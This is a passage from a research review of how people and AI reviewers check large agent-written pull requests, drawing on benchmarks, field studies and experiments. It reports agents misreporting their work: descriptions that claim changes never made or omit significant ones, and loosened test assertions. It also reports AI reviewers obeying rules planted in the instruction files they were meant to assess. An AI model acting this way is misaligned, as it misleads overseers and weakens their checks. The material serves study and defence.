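Half of the open-source bugs came from review comments that led the author to fix something before the merge. The other half came from later bug fixes. For these, the researchers took the lines that each fix changed or deleted, used Git's history to find the pull request that last edited them, and had an AI model discard doubtful matches. When they checked 40 of the resulting bugs by hand, 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have caught.

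Each AI reviewer received the repository as it was before the change, along with the pull request's title, description and diff, but wasn't told that there was a bug. It listed its findings, most serious first, and three AI models voted on whether any finding matched the known bug. For four of the reviewers, the table gives the share of open-source bugs that each identified within its first five findings.

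| Model | Bugs people found before the merge | Bugs people found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The best result averages 71.9% across the two groups, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. A review by Claude Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes. Bugs that the original human reviewers missed were harder for every model.

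Yang and colleagues also classified the bugs by whether a reader could recognise them from the diff alone. The odds of detection were 2.62 times as high for bugs visible in the diff as for bugs that required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a reviewer that finds half of the less visible bugs (odds of 1) should find about 72% of comparable visible ones (odds of 2.62).

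"Comparable" here means that the calculation adjusts for differences in diff size, bug severity, model and several other factors. An AI model labeled which bugs were visible, and its labels agreed with people's reasonably well but not perfectly. Labeling errors usually make a difference look smaller than it is.

On the private repositories, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, though it isn't clear whether this is a relative drop or one in percentage points. A reviewer that finds 70% of bugs in open-source code would find about 52% in private code if the drop is relative, or 44.5% if it is in percentage points. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, but this difference explained just a fifth of the gap in performance. Unfamiliar code may explain some of the rest, since the models can't have seen these repositories in training.

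The reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. When they missed the bug, they had usually opened the right file. But that file will normally be in the diff. In the parcel example it would be `parcels.py`, and a reviewer could open it every time without looking at `weekly_email.py`. The reviewers also spent only 8% of their steps running code, which is often the easiest way to discover a failure in another file.

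CRBugBench includes only bugs that people eventually found, so 71.9% isn't the share of all bugs. The private and open-source projects may each contain many that nobody has noticed. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, and the scoring ignored any that didn't match the known bug, whether right or wrong.

The researchers' method of tracing later fixes probably misses many of the bugs this section describes. Suppose a developer repairs the weekly email by writing `len(entry["parcels"] or [])`. Git's history leads from that line to whoever first wrote the email program, not to the agent that changed `open_parcels`. The researchers' filter might well discard the match, since the email code was correct when it was written. The method therefore likely undercounts bugs that developers repair in the caller, and the real disadvantage for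 hidden bugs could be larger than measured.

### Arranging a diff by function calls

One response is to change the order in which reviewers read the code. Gyawali and colleagues built a review page called CG-Diff around a call graph, which is a map of which functions call which. The page starts with the changed functions that no other changed function calls. Under each one, it lists the changed functions it calls, then the changed ones those call, and so on. Reviewers can follow a chain of calls and click from a call to the function's definition.

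To see how often this would be useful, they analysed 7,490 pull requests from popular Python projects. In 39.6% of them, at least half of the changed functions called or were called by another changed function. In the median pull request, only 30% did. The other functions would appear on their own or grouped with methods of the same class.

Three professional engineers and four academic researchers then tried the page. Each spent 25 minutes reviewing one pull request on GitHub and 25 minutes reviewing another in CG-Diff, while thinking aloud. In CG-Diff, participants used the tree of calls to get an overview and decide what to read next. On GitHub, they relied more on scrolling and the browser's search, and one gave up looking for a function.

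CG-Diff's new page also confused some participants. When two chains call the same function, the page lists it in both, and one participant couldn't tell whether the author had duplicated code or the page was showing it twice. Another thought some changes were missing, because it wasn't obvious where the page showed edits outside functions, such as imports. Two participants still started with the familiar list of files.

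The study suggests that people navigate an unfamiliar change more easily with CG-Diff, but it didn't measure whether they found more bugs. The researchers also chose pull requests with few references to code outside the change, which avoids the situation where the call graph would help most.

CG-Diff wouldn't have helped with the parcels, because nobody edited the code that fails. It would show `open_parcels` as the start of a chain with nothing below it.

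### Adding context that doesn't help

An AI reviewer could instead receive extra code from the rest of the project along with the diff. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, tested this on 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Their benchmark contains 1,505 review comments, which experienced engineers checked and sorted by how much context each one required. About half needed only the hunk, 518 needed the rest of the file, and 233 needed information from elsewhere in the project. (Most of the comments came from AI models, which may find local problems more easily, so the last group could be larger in practice.)

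In one version of the test, a program added the three pieces of code whose meaning seemed most similar to the changed code. This lowered the overall score for four of the five models, but by less than one percentage point each, so the extra code mostly made no difference. On the 233 comments that depended on the wider project, where the extra code should have helped, three models found fewer problems than before and two found slightly more.

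Similarity is a poor guide to which code a change affects. The code most like `open_parcels` is probably another database lookup, such as `open_invoices`. The weekly email program, which is the code that will fail, has almost nothing in common with `open_parcels` apart from the word "parcels". Giving a model three similar functions therefore adds to what it has to read without showing it the email program.

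Zhang and colleagues also let the models search the project themselves, using Claude Code. With search, 39.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's comments were correct, up from 8.7%, but it found 10.1% of the known problems, down from 42.9%. These models date from 2025. The newer reviewers in CRBugBench also search for themselves and do much better, although the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

### What call graphs and tests can recover

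A call graph of the whole project, including unchanged files, would connect `open_parcels` to the weekly email in three steps. A call graph can't capture every connection, though, and a test catches a failure only if the test creates the conditions that trigger it.

| Route | Call graph of the whole project | What a test has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Return value | Finds the callers, but not which one fails | Send the email to a customer with no parcels |
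| Default argument | Finds every call, including the unaffected ones | Check the sales total after a cancelled order |
| Shared state | Usually misses the connection | Sort the basket, then look up the newest item |
| Inheritance | Usually finds the subclass | Log several messages through the subclass |
| Name put together at run time | Usually misses the call | Pay by card |
| Data format | Misses the other program | Give the file to the warehouse program |

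Line coverage wouldn't reveal a missing test for the weekly email either, since a test with one customer and one parcel runs every line of `weekly_email.py` and passes. If the email test uses a stand-in for `digest_data` that returns a fixed list in which one customer has `[]`, it will still pass after the change, because the stand-in returns what the real function used to return. A test that once covered the right case may also have lost its assertion.

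Tests do have the big advantage of working even when nobody knows how two pieces of code are connected. A test that pays by card fails if somebody deletes `pay_by_card`, however the program looks it up. For the warehouse file, the two teams could share a sample file and use it in each program's tests. Changing the date format would then either make the shop's tests fail or require a change to the sample, which the warehouse team would see.

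Researchers have paid little attention to how well AI tools do this kind of analysis. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 15 datasets about understanding and analysing changes, 14 from before large language models and only one since. They recommend new benchmarks for impact analysis, working out what else a change affects.

### When the list of affected code is too long

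A list of everything a change could affect can be too long for a reviewer to check carefully. If every function has four callers, following the calls back three steps gives 4 + 16 + 64, or 84 functions. For a function that formats dates or writes log messages, the list could include most of the program. In the parcel example, only one of the 84 might fail, and a reviewer who has checked the first 30 without finding a problem is likely to skim the rest. They may not open the next such list at all.

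A useful list therefore depends on what changed. Where code expects a list, `None` causes an error only if the code takes its length, loops over it or picks an item from it, and a type checker can find many of those places. The checker works less well when the value passes through a plain dictionary, as it does in `account.py`, because it may lose track of the type of the value stored under "parcels". For a changed default, the list can omit every call that sets the argument explicitly. The remaining calls can go in order of risk, starting with those that no test covers.

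An author can also make the direct callers appear in the diff by renaming the function. If the agent had renamed it `open_parcels_or_none`, `account.py` would have stopped working until somebody edited it, and the reviewer would have seen that edit. Renaming is a nuisance for a library that other projects use, and it wouldn't have brought `weekly_email.py` into the diff. For the shop, the best fix is to keep returning an empty list.

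## What do people miss when they review large patches written by agents?

A reviewer who approves the edit to `open_parcels` knows from the changed line that the function now returns `None`, but doesn't know that this will stop the weekly email. Another reviewer might approve a pull request without opening the collapsed file that contains the bug, or misread a Cyrillic letter as a Latin one. These are different mistakes, and the table sorts the gaps from earlier sections by the one they mostly lead to.

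| What goes wrong | Gaps that lead to it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer never opens the change | Collapsed files, files past a size limit, the code of new packages |
| The reviewer sees the change but doesn't notice a problem | Look-alike characters, hidden whitespace, one bad snapshot among 200 good ones |
| The reviewer notices the change but doesn't grasp what it will do | Settings, permissions, binary files, new return values and defaults |

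A loosened assertion can lead to either of the last two mistakes. A reviewer may scroll past it, or read `is not None` and think it strict enough.

Large patches probably make all three mistakes more common, because reviewers leave more files unopened and give each line less attention, and more code elsewhere depends on the edits.

### Which records could tell these mistakes apart?

A review site could record which files each reader opened. If nobody opened a file, nobody reviewed it on the site, though someone may have read it in a terminal. "Viewed" ticks are weaker evidence, since anyone can tick a file without reading it.

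Researchers rarely have records of which files reviewers opened. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a dataset whose main tables include comments, approvals and a history of events, but not file views.

Most studies therefore rely on comments. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that each extra file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate is constant, ten extra files cut the odds by 60%, which would lower a file's chance of a comment from 50% to 29%. This would fit reviewers tiring or stopping before the end of the list, but a file without comments may also be fine. A comment also doesn't mean that the reviewer found the bug. Files near the top of the list received more comments, yet developers later had to fix bugs in over 57% of them. The comments may have been about style or naming.

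An older experiment, *First Come First Served* (2022), is better evidence that order itself matters. The researchers planted a defect in each of two files and randomized which file reviewers saw first. A file's position affected the outcome of the review.

A later bug fix shows that somebody missed something, but not whether they failed to notice the change or misjudged it. Someone would have to ask the reviewer to find out.

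### How much human review takes place?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts reviews of agents' pull requests in AIDev repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. It then compares agents' pull requests with people's in the repositories that had both.

| | Agents, all these repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
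|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The paper's summary says that most agent-written pull requests receive no review and that AI agents dominate the reviews of the rest. The first claim is true only of the left-hand column. In the shared repositories, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to get a review, and people took part in reviewing both about equally often. This comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. Outside those repositories, 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, but the study has no human pull requests from there for comparison. Many of these projects may have a single maintainer who doesn't write reviews for anyone's work.

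Even the 61.4% figure should be treated with caution, because Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed. Their total of 39,122 comments exactly matches the number of general discussion comments in AIDev, which stores 28,875 verdicts (such as approvals) and 19,450 comments on particular lines in separate tables. They therefore seem to have left out the verdicts and line comments. If so, a pull request that a maintainer approved or criticised line by line could count as unreviewed. A bare "thanks" from a person, however, counts as human review.

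Agents' pull requests differed from people's more in what humans wrote on them than in how often humans took part. In the shared repositories, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's. A long discussion may therefore be partly somebody telling the agent what to do next. This makes it harder to interpret the finding in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on the pull requests of four out of five agents, although agents' work merged faster on average.

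If patches grow quickly enough, reviewers can leave more comments per pull request but fewer per line. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. That rate was far lower for accounts that submit automated work in bulk. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

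### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on much better records, from a mid-sized business-to-business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

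Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline in the tenth month. Comparing developers with their own earlier output, and removing trends that affected the whole company, gives a smaller gain of about 1.46 times. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

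| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests were still approved without a comment. Because there were many more pull requests, the median reviewer approved roughly twice as many without a comment each month, but still wrote only about three reviews with comments a month.

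When volume also grows, the percentages understate the increase in unreviewed pull requests. For every 1,000 pull requests before, 110 had no human review. If volume grew 3.1-fold from the same starting point, there are now 3,100, and 992 of them have no human review, nine times as many as before. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 390 to about 650, so people were reviewing more overall but still falling behind. Automated review only partly replaces human review, since even the strongest AI reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found only about a third of known defects.

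After the goal was announced, and adjusting for author, month and size, pull requests with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Human review fell across the company's work as a whole.

Meanwhile, the merge rate stayed flat and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. These figures don't establish that the missing reviews were harmless. A flat merge rate mainly shows that the extra work was merged, and it can stay flat while worse code passes if reviewers approve changes more readily.

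Reverts are better evidence, because bad code that gets through review should cause more of them. However, the number of reverts can rise while their share of pull requests falls. At April 2026 usage levels, AI adoption was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon opened bug fixes in the same repository after merging AI-labelled work, and found no sign of it. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But the measures cover a short period and don't count outages, undiscovered bugs or code that is becoming harder to maintain. The median pull request grew only from 35 lines to 61, so the study is more about reviewers having too many patches than about patches being too large to read.

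### Reverts count only the mistakes that someone noticed

*When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,580 pull requests by five agents and found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of them, or about 890. The share ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot.

The 2.66% figure counts only reverts, so it can leave out failures. Before reverting a change, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to that change and decide that removing it is better than repairing it. Suppose an agent working on the shop breaks the home page, loosens an assertion and includes cancelled orders in the sales report. Someone will probably revert the first change within the hour. The loosened assertion does no visible harm until another change breaks the delivery function, and nobody may question the sales report for months. When somebody does, they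 will probably fix it with a new commit, which doesn't count as a revert.

The gaps in a diff view therefore affect this figure in two ways. They help mistakes get past the reviewer, and those mistakes are often hard to see afterwards too.

The 2.66% may also include reverts made before a merge. Oukay and colleagues describe changes that people judged unsuitable after integration, but they count pull requests that contain a reverting commit. An author can revert a commit on the proposed branch while still working on it, and such a revert might mean that review worked. Differences between agents are equally hard to interpret, since people may give one agent harder tasks or check its work more closely.

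In 500 reverting commits that the researchers read by hand, side effects and overengineering accounted for 22.33% of the reasons for reverting, incorrect behaviour for 22.13% and dependency problems for 12.47%. Side effects and dependencies are among the things a diff shows worst, so reviewers plausibly miss many more of these problems than anyone reverts.

### What reviewers missed before agents

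People missed bugs in review long before agents wrote code. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), Michael Fagan reported in 1976 that formal inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing. Unlike nearly all pull request reviews, those inspections had a small team with assigned roles go through the code in a meeting and record each defect.

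An often-cited figure for modern review is that 54% of reviews at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, missed bugs. It comes from *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015), which studied 28,127 reviews of changes from 2013. Like CRBugBench, the study traced the lines that each bug fix removed back to an earlier commit. If that commit was older than the bug report, the study counted its review as having missed a bug.

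Of the 429 traced commits the researchers checked, 39 changed only formatting, comments or blank lines. A bigger problem is that Mozilla's bug tracker also contained feature requests, which the researchers couldn't separate from bugs. If a developer rewrote lines to add a feature, the review of the original lines could count as a failure.

*RippleGUItester* (2026) gives a much lower figure for Firefox, using Mozilla's records of which change caused which bug. Of 97,347 pull requests merged between May 2019 and January 2025, 12.2% introduced a new bug. That is an underestimate, since some bugs go undetected and others never get linked to their cause. The difference between 54% and 12.2% is probably due more to the two ways of counting than to any improvement in Mozilla's reviewers.

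Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to miss bugs when the patch was larger, when they had less experience, or when they had more reviews waiting. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) also linked larger changes at Firefox to more regressions (bugs in things that used to work). But a large patch has more places for bugs, so this doesn't prove that people read large patches less carefully.

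The 2015 study also excluded the largest 5% of commits, all those over 650 lines, to remove code imports and mass clean-ups. A 6,000-line pull request from an agent would have been far outside its sample. The study also excluded commits that changed only binary files.

### An experiment with planted defects

When researchers plant defects in code, they know exactly what reviewers could have found. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function, which the participant could read, edit, run and ask the agent about. Two of the functions were correct, two contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and two passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic behaviour.

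Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager would have learned very little by asking reviewers whether they were sure.

Time spent was a better clue to whether people caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though finding and fixing a defect takes time. Programming skill also mattered, and beginners fixed 17% of silent defects while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

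A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty (from 8% fixed to 75%), but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, a run of good patches from an agent is not a good reason to review the next one less carefully.

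Participants in this experiment had only one function to read, so they couldn't miss a defect by failing to open a file. They still missed 61% of the defects, even though none of the code was hidden, mostly because they ran general checks that couldn't expose the defect or saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it. Results would probably be worse on a large patch, but most participants were intermediate programmers working on unfamiliar tasks, and a maintainer who knows the project might do much better.

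Other experiments have similar limits. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) gave students AI-written code with planted bugs, most of them small local changes that resembled ordinary slips. None of these experiments tests what happens when the bug is in a collapsed file or in a caller that the diff leaves out.

### Is light review good enough for low-risk changes?

Reviewers have limited time, and much of what agents submit is harmless. Twenty minutes spent reviewing a spelling correction in the documentation leaves less time for the payment code. In the Mozilla study, reviewers with longer queues missed more bugs, so careful review of everything could let more serious mistakes through than careful review of a well-chosen part. One proposal is for companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

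*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of agents. Of these, 11 preferred to check an agent's work at key milestones, and another 2 only when something risky or unexpected happened. But the most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

Someone has to decide which changes are low-risk, and the first screen of a diff is a poor basis for that decision. In the 6,000-line example, the page initially displayed 11% of the changed lines. A one-line version bump can install malware, and a "documentation" change can move an example file into the folder where GitHub runs it. People did not review agents' infrastructure changes noticeably more often than agents' other changes, which suggests that they don't reliably pick out the riskier ones.

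This is a good argument against letting reviewers judge risk at a glance, but not against light review. A program can sort pull requests using Git's complete list of changes and send anything it can't classify to a person. For example, a rule might let a pull request skip human review only if it edits existing text files in `docs`, moves nothing and changes no permissions. Such a rule will sometimes send a harmless change to a person, but that is a minor drawback.

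The team also needs to check whether the rule works, which is easiest to do by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of the skipped pull requests. If one in 20 contains a serious mistake, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Finding none would be reassuring, as long as the reviewers are good at spotting such mistakes.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter test for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This is far too slow for every pull request, but unlike an approval, it checks whether anyone understands the change.

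### The experiment that is missing

There doesn't seem to be any study that measures how often reviewers miss each type of hidden change. It would need professional developers, realistic patches of a few thousand lines, and two versions of every planted mistake, one hidden and one in plain view:

| Planted mistake | Hidden version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery fee | In a collapsed file | In an open file |
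| Wrong web address | Look-alike letter | Obviously different letter |
| Weakened test | Far from the code it used to protect | Next to that code |
| Shorter payment timeout | Changed line only | Changed line with the resulting settings |
| `open_parcels` returns `None` | Failing caller not shown | Failing caller shown |

Each reviewer would get a random selection of patches, without knowing how many mistakes they contained. Some patches should contain none, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

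The review page would record what was on the screen, so the researchers could tell whether the reviewer ever opened the changed line. If the line appeared and the reviewer said nothing, the researchers would first ask what the pull request changes for customers, then show the line and ask what it does. A reviewer who doesn't remember the edit probably didn't notice it, while one who remembers it but predicts the wrong result didn't understand its consequence. Eye tracking could confirm that a reviewer looked at the line, but it can't replace the questions. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants' gaze didn't reliably distinguish those who caught a defect from those who missed it.

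The main obstacle is the time that reviews take. A study needs about 95 reviews of each version to detect a difference between, say, 60% and 40% of mistakes found. With ten versions and an hour per review, that is 950 hours of professional developers' time, which may explain why researchers have preferred short tasks with students.

People also look harder when they know they are being studied, so this experiment would probably underestimate how much they miss at work. A team could get a more realistic estimate by agreeing that a colleague will occasionally plant a mistake in a real pull request. James Fuller did this at curl, but without warning anyone. The colleague would need to block the merge so that a missed mistake doesn't reach customers.

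## Can an agent's summary or an automated reviewer make up for what the diff omits?

A pull request's description and an automated review can both have the same gaps as the diff view. The description comes from whoever made the change, and the automated reviewer usually starts from the same diff as the human reviewer. A reviewer with a long queue of pull requests will probably read the description first and then the automated review, since both are much shorter than the diff.

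### Why a summary leaves things out

If the agent that edited `open_parcels` had checked the weekly email, it would probably have kept the empty list. It didn't check, so it couldn't mention the email in its description either.

Descriptions also omit some side edits, such as a loosened assertion or a new file permission, because a description explains the purpose of a change and these edits are seldom part of it. These small edits are also the easiest to miss on a review page.

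Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They measured how many words each description shared with its diff, and used two language models (CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT) to estimate how close the two were in meaning.

| Median similarity, where 1 is identical | Agents | People |
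|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, by CodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Meaning, by GraphCodeBERT | 0.83 | 0.81 |

By this measure, agents describe their work at least as well as people do. However, the scores measure similarity, not completeness. If a pull request has 400 lines for a new page and one line that shortens the payment timeout, a description that covers only the page should score almost as well as one that covers both. The 0.94 is also less impressive than it looks, because even the worst match among the agents' pull requests scored 0.72.

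### Descriptions that don't match the change

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for clear mismatches between description and code in 23,247 pull requests by agents. They scored each one on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. They flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%.

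The true figure is probably higher. In a sample of 600 that the researchers labelled by hand, the score found only 55% of the mismatches, and 74% of its flags were correct. If those rates held across the full dataset, there would be about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%. The count also treats partly accurate descriptions as accurate, and a description that leaves out a changed timeout would usually count as partly accurate.

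Gong and colleagues also used a different model from the two above to look for mismatches by comparing meanings. This method flagged 60% of all the pull requests, but only 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct.

They then read 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inaccurate. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was claiming a change the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Reviewers can catch a false claim fairly easily by looking for the promised change, but an omission gives them nothing to look for. Omissions were the most common problem in refactoring, at 40.5%, and reviewers may already be less watchful there.

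Maintainers merged only 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest, but much of that gap comes from GitHub Copilot. It wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and maintainers merged just 3.4% of those. Some were probably unfinished drafts, since the researchers advise reviewers to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the merge rates are about 62% for flagged pull requests and 83% for the rest. Flagged pull requests were still less likely to be merged after adjusting for agent and size, so bad descriptions may put some maintainers off.

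### A summary next to a mechanical list

Suppose a coding agent submits a pull request to the online shop with this description: "Adds a page where customers can follow their parcels. Upgrades `parcel-status` to 2.5.0 and updates the tests." Every word is true. Git can produce its own list of what changed:

```sh
git diff --numstat --summary origin/main...origin/new-client
```

```
1	1	config/live.yml
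36	6	package-lock.json
1	1	package.json
1	1	parcels.py
0	0	tasks/clean.sh
1	1	tests/test_shipping.py
412	0	tracking.py
-	-	zones.db
 mode change 100644 => 100755 tasks/clean.sh
 create mode 100644 tracking.py
```

The table compares the two.

| Change | Agent's description | Git's list | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking page | A new page | 412 new lines | Whether it works |
| Package upgrade | An upgrade to 2.5.0 | 44 lines in two files | What the new packages do |
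| Looser assertion | "Updates the tests" | One line replaced | That the test is weaker |
| Payment timeout | Nothing | One line replaced | Which environments use it |
| Delivery prices | Nothing | A binary file changed | Which prices changed |
| Clean-up script | Nothing | Now executable | What will run it |
| `open_parcels` | Nothing | One line replaced | What its callers do with `None` |
| Weekly email | Nothing | Nothing | That it will fail |

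The description explains the purpose of the change but misses half of the edited files. A project can have CI post Git's list, which includes every edited file but no explanations, and require the author to give a reason for each entry. An agent could still write "minor fix" beside the timeout, but the reviewer would know that the file had changed. For a pull request with hundreds of files, the CI script could list settings, permissions and binary files first.

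The last row needs a different remedy because the weekly email isn't among the changed files. An automated reviewer could in principle find the email.

### Which files does an automated reviewer read?

An automated reviewer gives a language model the diff, and often access to the rest of the project, then posts the model's comments on the pull request. (Sometimes the author and the reviewer are the same product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found this in most of the agent-written pull requests that had an AI review.)

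An automated reviewer's settings may keep some files from the model. Leaving out lockfiles or generated code creates the same gap as collapsing them on the diff page, but it is harder to notice. A collapsed file still shows its name and a button to expand it. If the tool posts no comment on a lockfile, the reader can't tell whether the model read it and found nothing wrong or never received it.

Some products report when they skip a whole pull request. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, had to remove notices from bots that had skipped or failed a review before they could count the actual reviews. These notices don't help if the tool reviews most of a pull request and silently leaves out one file.

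A team can test its own review tool in a scratch repository by putting the same obvious fault in an ordinary source file, a file marked as generated, a minified file and a source file of several thousand lines. It can also add a package address on an unknown server to a lockfile. Each fault needs its own pull request, since a model may report a repeated fault only once. If the tool reports the fault in the ordinary file but repeatedly misses it in the generated one, it is probably skipping generated files. The team should repeat the test occasionally because vendors can change the rules.

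Even a tool that reads the whole lockfile has to download the packages to see their code.

### Instructions for coding agents

Yang, He and Zhou studied changes to agents' instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`. They collected 2,870 pull requests from popular repositories and found that only 792 had received a comment that raised a real concern about the instructions. People and AI tools tended to raise different concerns:

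| Share of comments about | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing from the instructions | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A false statement about the project | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Spelling, layout or formatting | 2.8% | 19.0% |

In one case, a maintainer pointed out that the instructions mentioned a `public` folder that the project didn't have.

People and AI both reviewed 139 pull requests that contained an instruction file written by AI. In 109 of them (78%), a person raised a concern that the AI had missed. This is good evidence that people still contribute something, but the comparison is biased toward them. A person who can see the AI's comments has little reason to repeat them, so whatever the person adds will tend to be new. The study also doesn't report how often the AI raised a valid concern that the people had missed.

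The researchers then ran three AI reviewers, with access to the full repository, on 446 of the pull requests. Of 1,912 human concerns, Codex raised 1.3%, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they raised only 6.9%.

The scoring was strict: an AI review got credit for a human concern only if a judge could quote a passage from it that raised the same point in the same direction. The proposed fix could differ, but a different valid criticism earned no credit. About a third of the human concerns were that something was missing from an instruction file. One person might ask for a list of prerequisites and another for an example command, and these wouldn't match. The study doesn't report how many of these concerns a second human reviewer would have raised, so it is hard to know how bad 3.9% is.

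Strict scoring probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Yang, He and Zhou cite a benchmark for ordinary code in which single tools found 20 to 32% of the issues people had raised. Some of the AI reviews were plainly wrong. OpenCode praised one instruction file for its correct folder structure, even though the file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

An agent reviewing a change to agent instructions may load the proposed `AGENTS.md` as its own orders, and in several cases the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess. If someone proposes a rule that reviewers should ignore changes to tests, the reviewer may follow it. It is safer to have the reviewer follow the instructions from the main branch and to give it the proposed version only as text to examine.

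### Reviews that find the defect and approve the patch

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested newer models on a narrower question. They used 90 agent-written Django patches that had passed a benchmark's usual tests. Stronger tests and a later check of the labels classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could run code but couldn't see the stronger tests. The table gives the share of wrong patches that each accepted.

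| Effort | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67% | 65% | 78% |
| Medium | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| High | 45% | 49% | 51% |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches but rejected only 2 to 7 of the 35 correct ones. If one submitted patch in six is wrong, Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83.3% of those submitted to 91.2% of those accepted. That is a useful improvement for about 12 cents a review, but approval is not proof that a patch is correct, since about one accepted patch in eleven would still be wrong.

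The models accepted wrong patches 290 times in total. In 111 of these reviews, the model's written feedback described the defect that the stronger test checks for, and in another 64 it partly described it. A team that looks only at the verdict would miss this information, so the comments on an approved patch are worth reading.

The models may sometimes have had good reason to pass the patch. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so a reviewer who notices the problem and decides that nobody asked for that behaviour isn't clearly mistaken. An AI model judged what the bug reports required, and other models decided which reviews had named the defect, but no person checked either set of judgements. Opus at high effort accepted only one of the six patches where the requirement was clear, but six patches are too few to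 give a reliable rate.

Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose tool uses AI review to decide whether code may go through. Their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate doesn't favour the product.

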